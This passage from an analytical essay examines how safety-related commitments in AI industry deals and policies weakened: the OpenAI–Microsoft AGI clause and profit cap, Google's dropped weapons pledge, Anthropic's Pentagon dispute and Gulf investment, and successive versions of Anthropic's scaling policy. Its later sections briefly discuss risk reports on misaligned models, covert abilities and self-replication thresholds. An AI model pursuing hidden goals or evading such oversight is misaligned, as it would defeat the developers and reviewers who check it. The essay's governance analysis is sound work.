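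The same agreement changed most parts of the AGI clause:

| Feature | 2019 | 2023, according to press reports | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AGI | AGI, with a profit test of about $100 billion | AGI |
| Obligation | Microsoft gets nothing built after AGI | Accounts conflict | Microsoft keeps rights to models, but loses exclusivity, its share of revenue and access to research methods |
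| Decider | OpenAI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI, if the panel agrees |
| Verifier | None announced | None announced | Independent expert panel |
| Penalty | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Microsoft's access to research methods would end in 2030 if the panel had not verified AGI by then. The panel could reject a declaration of AGI that came too early, but OpenAI announced no way for it to act if OpenAI reached AGI and did not declare it. The new check therefore mainly protected Microsoft, which would lose money from a declaration, and did little for members of the public who might worry about a delayed one.

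Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not define. The clause's central obligation had weakened greatly, and the companies removed most of what remained in April 2026.

### What the nonprofit lost with the cap

Removing the cap ended the nonprofit's claim to all returns above it, but the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake in the new company, worth about $130 billion at the time. David Schizer, a nonprofit law expert who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay everyone their maximum. The nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 percent, and it would then get everything above $275 billion.

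The nonprofit's claim therefore depended heavily on OpenAI's profits. The table shows what the nonprofit would receive at different levels of total profit, in billions of dollars.

| Total to share | 2023 terms, before any increase | 2023 terms, after four increases | 26 percent of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 6 | 13 at most | 72 |
| 500 | 231 | 13 at most | 130 |
| 1,000 | 731 | 442 | 260 |
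| 2,000 | 1,731 | 1,442 | 520 |

These rough figures assume that every investor's cap rose by 20 percent a year. They leave out investors who arrived after 2023 and the extra shares that the nonprofit will receive if the stock price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit does better with the stock than it would have under the original caps if the total is below about $360 billion. After four increases in the caps, that threshold is about $750 billion.

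The nonprofit thus gave up most of the gains from an extraordinary success in return for a larger share of an ordinary one. OpenAI had designed the cap for the extraordinary case, in which AGI would create far more wealth than the company owed its investors. That case no longer looks remote, since Luciano-Adams puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion by May 2026. A cautious charity might still prefer stock, which it can sell, to a promise of profits above a cap that rose every year. The 2025 change looks better for the public partly because the 2023 agreement had already weakened the cap.

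### Who wanted the terms gone

The return cap and the AGI clause weakened for somewhat different reasons. Microsoft had little need to fight the cap. Hood thought from the start that it barely mattered, and Microsoft also earned money from cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue. Wetter put Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025, and expected its total costs related to OpenAI to pass $100 billion by June 2026.

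The push to change the structure came largely from OpenAI. In February 2022, before ChatGPT and Microsoft's $10 billion investment, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One stated aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". In November 2017, well before Microsoft first invested, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it would be nice to be making the billions", and that he and his colleagues had been thinking about switching to a for-profit.

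The private notes make it difficult to argue that Microsoft forced a reluctant OpenAI toward profit, although they do not record decisions, and in the same month Brockman wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". SoftBank's condition also fits the shared-interest explanation, since a new investor hastened the loss of the cap. Microsoft's approval right was, if anything, an obstacle, because a fully independent OpenAI could have dropped the cap sooner and would not have had to give Microsoft anything in return for permission.

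Dependence explains more of what happened to the AGI clause, though some of that dependence was Microsoft's on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft had handed OpenAI much of the work of developing its core technology and was "taking a massive dependency" on it, GeekWire reported. Without strong models of its own, Microsoft could not tolerate a clause that might one day cut off its supply, so it had reason to ask for more access in each negotiation. In 2025 it also had a veto to trade for that access.

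OpenAI was strong enough by then to ask for something back. It regained its choice of cloud provider, its freedom to work with other companies, and some of the openness it had given up in 2019. It did not restore the return cap or Microsoft's exclusion from AGI. Microsoft would have strongly resisted being excluded from AGI again, but OpenAI itself had proposed ending the return cap.

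## Whether having other partners protects the terms

By 2025, OpenAI had more partners to choose from and still let its protective terms weaken. DeepMind and Anthropic help show whether that is typical. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so DeepMind cannot take its work elsewhere. Anthropic has several large investors and buys computing from competing cloud companies. If dependence on one partner erodes protective terms, they should have eroded most at DeepMind, less at OpenAI, and least at Anthropic.

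### DeepMind and its owner

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had a choice of buyers before Google bought it. Facebook also held talks with it, according to press reports. The Information reported in January 2014 that Google had agreed to create an ethics board as part of the deal. A year later Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told the journalist Steven Levy that the terms of the sale also kept its technology out of military and intelligence work.

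DeepMind gave up its ability to turn to another partner when it accepted the deal, though individual researchers could still resign. Google now owned the research and paid the bills. DeepMind's British accounts show a loss of about £477 million for 2019, and its parent also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year.

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, just after Google called off the talks, that their proposals had included a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Hassabis told staff that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Nobody ever published the names of the original ethics board's members, so outsiders cannot tell whether that board restrained anything.

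Much of this history rests on unnamed sources or on one side's account:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google agreed to an ethics board in 2014 | Press reports and remarks by DeepMind's founders; the sale agreement is private |
| The sale terms ruled out military and intelligence use | Hassabis's own account |
| Google ended the autonomy talks in 2021 | The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the talks |
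| Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the pledge in 2025 | Google's published principles |

If the reports are right, DeepMind's history fits the dependence view well. DeepMind won its protective terms while it had another buyer, and had little power to defend or extend them afterwards. Economists who study ownership would expect this, because the owner decides whatever a contract leaves open.

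Google's weapons pledge is different because Google made it and only Google could change it. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google responded with principles that included a list of applications it would not pursue. The list covered weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025, Google removed the list. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out any particular use.

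Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, 11 years after he reportedly insisted on keeping DeepMind out of military work. The post cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. He may have changed his mind or been speaking for his employer.

Dependence on a partner cannot explain why Google dropped the pledge. Its parent company earned about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so no funder or customer could have forced the change. Google's stated reasons are consistent with competition, and also with an interest it shares with its military customers, since both gain from a wider range of contracts. In 2018, the people Google most needed to keep were probably its own engineers, but they seem to have had less influence later. In May 2024, nine months before Google dropped the pledge, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 percent of the staff, signed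 a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Time.

### OpenAI gains a second large partner

In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that, in return, OpenAI would use 2 gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon's cloud would be the only one besides Microsoft's to sell OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI had been renting capacity from Google since the previous summer.

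This was a much better outside option than OpenAI had ever had, but OpenAI couldn't use all of it without Microsoft's consent. Their existing contract gave Microsoft's cloud, Azure, exclusive rights to some OpenAI products. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the renegotiation began because Microsoft worried the Amazon plan would breach that contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes themselves over several weeks.

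The companies announced the new terms on April 27:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | Some products only on Azure | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's license | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the expert panel verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a ceiling |
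| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Reportedly 20 percent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |

Palyekar (2026) relayed for Reuters a report by The Information that the ceiling was $38 billion. That figure comes from one unnamed person, and Reuters could not verify it. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who put OpenAI's rate at 20 percent. If both figures are right, OpenAI would reach the ceiling after earning $190 billion in qualifying revenue.

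OpenAI therefore got better commercial terms soon after it gained better alternatives, as bargaining theory predicts. But the AGI clause disappeared in the same agreement. As recently as February 27, the two companies had said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. When a protective term weakens just after the committed party has become stronger, that should count heavily against the view that dependence erodes such terms.

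It counts for less here because so little of the clause was left. According to OpenAI, the October 2025 terms would have let Microsoft keep OpenAI's models even after AGI, including their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and architecture. Apart from access to research methods, the terms Microsoft could still lose mainly affected how the companies divided their income.

The clause and the ceiling could each limit what OpenAI paid Microsoft. Suppose OpenAI expected to pay $60 billion by 2030 if the panel never verified AGI and $20 billion if it did so early, and thought the two equally likely. Its average expected payment would be $40 billion, so a fixed ceiling of $38 billion would be worth slightly more to it than the clause. OpenAI could also stop worrying about what a panel might decide. Microsoft no longer had to worry that a declaration would cut off its income.

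The old arrangement's limits on computing may have mattered more to the public. The October agreement limited how much computing Microsoft could put into models if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone declared that it had been reached. These limits were loose, well above the size of the largest systems at the time, but they restricted something other than money. The April announcement does not mention them, and it is unclear whether they still apply.

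The April agreement is consistent with the dependence view, because Microsoft had already won the rights that mattered most by October 2025, when OpenAI needed its approval for the restructuring. OpenAI's use of its new bargaining strength is more revealing. It got wider cloud access and a ceiling on its payments, but none of the published accounts mentions a request to restore a safeguard. OpenAI may have made one privately, but the simpler explanation is that it cared more about being able to sell through Amazon.

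OpenAI also had to go back to Microsoft for permission for the Amazon deal. In 2025, SoftBank's investment had similarly depended on a restructuring that Microsoft could block. A new partner gives a developer better alternatives, but if the old contract restricts what the new partner wants, the old partner gets another chance to bargain.

Microsoft hinted that it might challenge the Amazon deal but never went to court, and it had good reasons not to. Foley notes that Microsoft had $625 billion of unfilled cloud orders, and that 45 percent of them, about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. A long legal fight would have put Microsoft's largest known order at risk. Microsoft was also working more closely with Anthropic by then, so Microsoft and OpenAI had become less dependent on each other.

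### Anthropic refuses a customer

Anthropic has spread its funding and computing more widely. Amazon had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Google was also an early investor. In November 2025, Nvidia promised up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. It also uses Amazon's and Google's clouds and chips. Losing any one of these companies would hurt Anthropic, but it could turn to the others.

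The Pentagon was a fairly small customer of Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of their dispute, most of which neither side contests. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides discussed a wider deployment. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses".

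Anthropic agreed to drop most of the terms. Its policy for military users was already looser than the one for ordinary customers, and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each limit. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current models too unreliable to control them. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense, so Anthropic could loosen that limit as models improve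 without contradicting its reasoning.

Both limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. Under the test for erosion, the obligation was clear but verification was very weak.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and told him the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

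Hegseth's announcement threatened the other partnerships that made refusal possible. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the announcement, read literally, would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. Having several partners protects a developer less if they all depend on the same customer. The formal letter that followed was narrower, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it left the vast majority of Anthropic's customers unaffected. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was in one way more serious, because a company cannot walk away from a government that can compel it to supply its product.

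### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the court that if all the restrictions stood, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

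These are a plaintiff's estimates, and some of the damage never happened because a judge suspended the measures in late March. But the company says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It had still raised another $65 billion from investors by June, and it listed on the stock market in November. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but a company that relied on the Pentagon for most of its income probably could not have.

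Rivals were more willing to agree. Hegseth had already ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include the "any lawful use" language. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said its agreement respected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while accepting use for all lawful purposes. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

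In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the military was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, by September, the military expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

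Anthropic kept its two limits in its own policy, but they did much less to protect the public because the Pentagon could buy similar technology elsewhere. The partner's alternatives matter as well as the developer's. If every major supplier had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or use the law to override them.

### Where the dispute stands

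Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

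The two courts disagreed about why the government punished Anthropic. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism. The private negotiations had been respectful, and on March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that "we are very close here." The appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

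If Lin is right, Anthropic might have kept both limits and lost only one contract had it stayed quiet. If the appeals court is right, the limits themselves led to the harsher consequences, and any supplier that insists on similar limits could face the same treatment. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation of its own. Several suppliers could then be nearly as vulnerable as one, because each would face the same powerful buyer.

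The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think the companies' structures help explain why Anthropic refused and OpenAI agreed. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that OpenAI can treat a military contract as a source of income for its charitable parent, which then spends the money on good causes. Anthropic has no such parent, so it has to justify the contract itself as part of its mission.

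This may explain how each board would defend its decision, but it doesn't determine what a board will decide. Amodei believes strongly in arming democracies with AI, so Anthropic could have justified the contract on mission grounds too. Its structure also didn't stop it from dropping its promise to pause that same month. A shortage of money can't explain why OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was unwilling to lose the Pentagon's business. Both companies could afford the loss, and OpenAI had just announced $110 billion of new investment.

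### Anthropic seeks Gulf money

Anthropic had been less firm in July 2025, when it decided to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei explained the decision in a leaked message to staff. WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All* reports that he expected the money to enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". He concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was too difficult a principle to run a business on.

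Before Anthropic sought Gulf funding, its CEO argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. CNBC reported in 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as an investor on national security grounds. But Anthropic had not published a rule against Gulf funding, so seeking it eroded a principle rather than a protective term in the strict sense.

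Amodei wanted investment from the region because he thought it could supply $100 billion or more, and that without this money Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He wanted the investors to have a financial stake but no control over the company. He recognized that the hope of more money in later rounds could give them soft power over Anthropic, and proposed to refuse if they asked for anything beyond a financial stake.

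Anthropic did not depend on a single partner in this episode, because Amazon and Google were already backing it. It needed more capital than they were providing, and it expected rivals to use that capital if it did not. The memo is unusually good evidence for this, since Amodei was explaining an embarrassing decision to his own staff and apparently did not expect outsiders to read it.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round in September 2025. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund, took part in the $65 billion round, adding to a stake it already held. Neither fund is publicly known to have asked Anthropic to change a safety rule, so the soft power that worried Amodei remains a possibility.

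### When several funders act as one

Suppose five funders are bidding for shares in a developer, and each would pay 20 more if the developer dropped a protective term. The developer can get a better price by playing them off against one another, but every bid is still 20 lower with the term than without it, so keeping the term costs 20 however many funders bid. This is true even if the funders don't coordinate, as long as they all want the term dropped.

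Competition between partners can still help indirectly, because a developer that gets a better price can more easily afford to keep a term it values at more than 20.

A sixth funder might pay only 5 more without the term, perhaps because it earns most of its money by selling the developer computing. If its bid is otherwise as good, the developer can choose it and keep the term at a cost of 5. One funder with different interests therefore protects the term better than several more like the first five. But if the sixth funder can supply only part of the money, the developer has to get the rest from the others, and they will again charge it 20 for the term. A developer that needs enormous sums will eventually use up the money available from the investors who mind its safeguards least.

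If each of five funders has a 20 percent chance of tolerating a term, and their views are independent, the chance that at least one tolerates it is 67 percent. If they all think alike, that chance is still only 20 percent.

AI developers share many of the same funders. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Semafor reports that MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Holding stakes in several developers could make an investor more tolerant of safety rules, because when one developer loses business by slowing down, some of that business goes to another in which the investor has a stake. But if a rule lowered profits across the whole industry, the investor could not make up the loss through its other stakes.

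### Commercial terms and protective terms

| Case | Could the committed party walk away? | Commercial result | Protective result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2014 to 2021 | Not after the sale | Funding from Google, but no independence | Reportedly left with a review board run mostly by Google executives |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Yes, it needed no partner | Free to pursue more military work | Pledge removed |
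| OpenAI and Microsoft, April 2026 | Partly | More cloud choice and a ceiling on payments | Remains of the AGI clause removed |
| Anthropic and the Gulf, 2025 | Yes, but it wanted more money | New investors | Principle abandoned |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Yes | Lost a customer and other business | Most limits dropped, two kept |

Commercial terms follow a developer's outside options fairly closely. DeepMind could not negotiate independence once it had no other buyer, while OpenAI won better terms soon after Amazon made its offer. Even Anthropic's losses fit this pattern, since it could refuse the Pentagon's terms only because it had other customers and plenty of capital.

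Protective terms depend much less on whether a developer has other partners. Google was the least dependent developer and still dropped its pledge. Having alternatives does seem to help when a partner demands a change that the developer really opposes, as the Pentagon did. But one such case is weak evidence, and the cases differ in more than dependence. A ban on autonomous weapons is easier to explain to staff and the public than a clause about intellectual property, so giving it up is more embarrassing.

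Anthropic's two decisions are the closest comparison, because the same chief executive made both within eight months and the company had several backers each time. The Gulf offered perhaps $100 billion, about 500 times the value of the Pentagon agreement. It also didn't ask Anthropic to change how it built or restricted its models, whereas the Pentagon wanted two specific limits removed. The money at stake and how much Anthropic cared about each term seem to explain the difference better than the number of partners it had.

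## Scaling policies that companies revise on their own

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use, the company published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which no longer included the promise to pause. Anthropic could revise this policy on its own, whereas the Pentagon needed Anthropic's signature to change their contract. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions to the policy, and its board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

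### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and set the safeguards each level required. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level.

The table scores each later version against the one before it.

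| Version | Pause promise | Capability thresholds | Security standard | Decider | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Weaker | Mixed | Weaker | Mixed | Stronger |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Same | Mixed | More detailed | Same | Same |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same | Same | Weaker | Same | Same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Much weaker | Mixed | Weaker for future models | Mixed | Stronger |
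| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer | Clearer | Same | Same | Same |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Same | Same | Same | Same | Stronger |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Same | Mixed | Same | Same | Same |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same | Harder to cross | Same | Same | Mixed |

Version 2.0 kept the pause promise but widened its exception for dangerous rivals. Anthropic's staff now had to argue that a model was well short of a threshold, instead of running tests that the board had approved in advance. This put the burden of proof on the company, but the new policy also dropped several fixed numbers. For example, it required only informal estimates where the first policy had called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help now triggered only further testing, rather than automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic also stopped promising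 that its basic security standard would protect against distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on another model's answers.

Some of these changes followed failures to comply. Besides the late evaluation, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous, and that the science of testing was too immature for a precise buffer. It may have been right, but it relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet, those on the buffer and the testing interval.

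Version 2.1 of Anthropic's scaling policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and another for models that could dramatically speed up progress. At the same time, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one. That promise was meant to stop the company from reaching a threshold without knowing how to recognize it.

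Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't require Anthropic to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that people seeking to make weapons were more likely to trick a released model than to steal one, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

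The central promise remained through all these edits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open with a public promise that Anthropic will not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

The five features in the test for erosion show how the policy changed in February 2026:

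| Feature | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability threshold | A threshold, often combined with conditions about rivals |
| Obligation | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Carry out company plans and report on risk; delay only in certain situations |
| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and trust if rivals' risks play a major role in the argument |
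| Verifier | Outside experts give input | Published reports, with full outside review in some cases |
| Penalty | None announced | None announced |

For AI that can automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that all leading developers be able to argue convincingly that even a top-tier state could not steal their models. This would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic's own plan is to complete "moonshot" security research projects, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats. The company can carry out that plan in full without reaching the security it recommends.

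The same two people decide whether to go ahead, but they now have much more discretion. Under the old policy, they judged whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards met the standard. They now also judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

In return, Anthropic must now publish a *risk report* every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must publicly acknowledge when a model is dangerous, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing those rivals, it must also describe how their safeguards compare with its own and what it has done to promote regulation.

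For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) builds its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend) from eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations section that this could be wrong. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument. Outsiders can challenge an argument like this claim by claim, which they could not do with a bare statement that a model was below a threshold.

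The safety roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The company says these are "not hard commitments", but that it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. One early goal was an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Staff finished the report in March 2026, and Anthropic had six weeks to set a follow-up goal or announce that it would not. In May it announced that it would not, because it had started a major project on the subject and saw no need for a separate goal with a deadline. The decision followed Anthropic's procedure but left the public with one fewer goal to hold the company to.

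Version 3.0 requires a full outside review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see a nearly complete report and may publish their disagreements.

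On balance, Anthropic's scaling policy eroded. Suppose a model crosses a threshold, its safeguards are inadequate, and several rivals are close behind with no better protections. Version 2.2 forbade Anthropic to continue unless it used the exception for dangerous rivals, while version 3.0 lets it continue if it explains why. Better reporting makes a dangerous decision harder to hide, but does not prevent Anthropic from making one.

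### How the key threshold moved

Two of the promises that survived in version 3.0, the promise to delay in certain situations and the requirement for outside review, depend on the definition of "highly capable." Anthropic changed that definition twice in five months.

Version 3.0 called a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress, which is the more demanding test because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

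Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, their "effective" computing grows ninefold. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, and effective computing would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

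Version 3.4 also sets out two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

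The new wording excludes an important case. Suppose progress would have halved this year because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI tools doubled it back to its earlier pace. AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it makes the remaining promises harder to trigger.

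Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons stricter in one respect and looser in another. The old version covered AI that significantly helped a capable team make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. The new one requires only damage comparable to the pandemic's, but the AI must be able to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, which is harder than giving significant help.

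Oversight also changed in small steps. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve or reject outside reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult it. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but lets it show the complete reports to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

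Anthropic's descriptions of its revisions are mostly accurate but tend to play them down. Its web page on version 3.1 describes two updates as minor, with no significant change to the substance, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold and lists a third update, on how the company uses internal feedback. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" for each risk report, while version 3.4 only requires Anthropic to ask for internal feedback.

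### Crossing the threshold on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had crossed the threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in a November 10 amendment to the prospectus for the company's share offering, but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. An amendment filed eight days earlier had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

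The company based its conclusion on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain. Using forecasts is a strength of the policy, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test scores, and a developer that waited for proof would act too late.

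Outside reviewers had suspected that the threshold was close. In its August report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR had access to the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times, compared with 81 times at a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

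This was a serious review, and Anthropic allowed it before the policy strictly required one. But the public could not follow much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up their research. That concern is understandable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's summary on the question that matters most.

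The policy's current requirements are unclear. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold, but Anthropic crossed it because of the expected pace of progress across several models, and the policy does not specify which of those models count. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead probably does not apply, since its rivals are so close behind. Zinner quotes the company as still "evaluating the implications".

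Version 2.2 would have been stricter. If a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic could not have kept training or deploying it without stronger safeguards. The question of whether this rule applied would have come up with the company's next model, whose main training it has postponed until January.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of adopting a version 3.0 that broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also thought the new policy was designed above all for flexibility, so its exact wording mattered less than that of earlier versions.

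Anthropic's simplest defense is that it always reserved the right to change the policy, which it calls a "living document". No published evidence shows that it trained or released a model in violation of the pause promise while that promise was in force. On this view, it repealed the promise without breaking it. Williams and Freund's point that no existing safeguard became weaker also supports the company's case.

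People can have grounds to complain when a company changes a promise, even if it reserved the right to amend it. Suppose a baker puts a sign in her window promising to close at 8 p.m., with a note that her hours may change, and a couple buys the apartment upstairs because of the sign. If she starts staying open until midnight, she has not broken the terms on the sign, but the couple can still complain that she encouraged them to rely on it. Anthropic encouraged similar reliance by recruiting on its reputation for responsible practices, which for some recruits presumably included its promise to pause.

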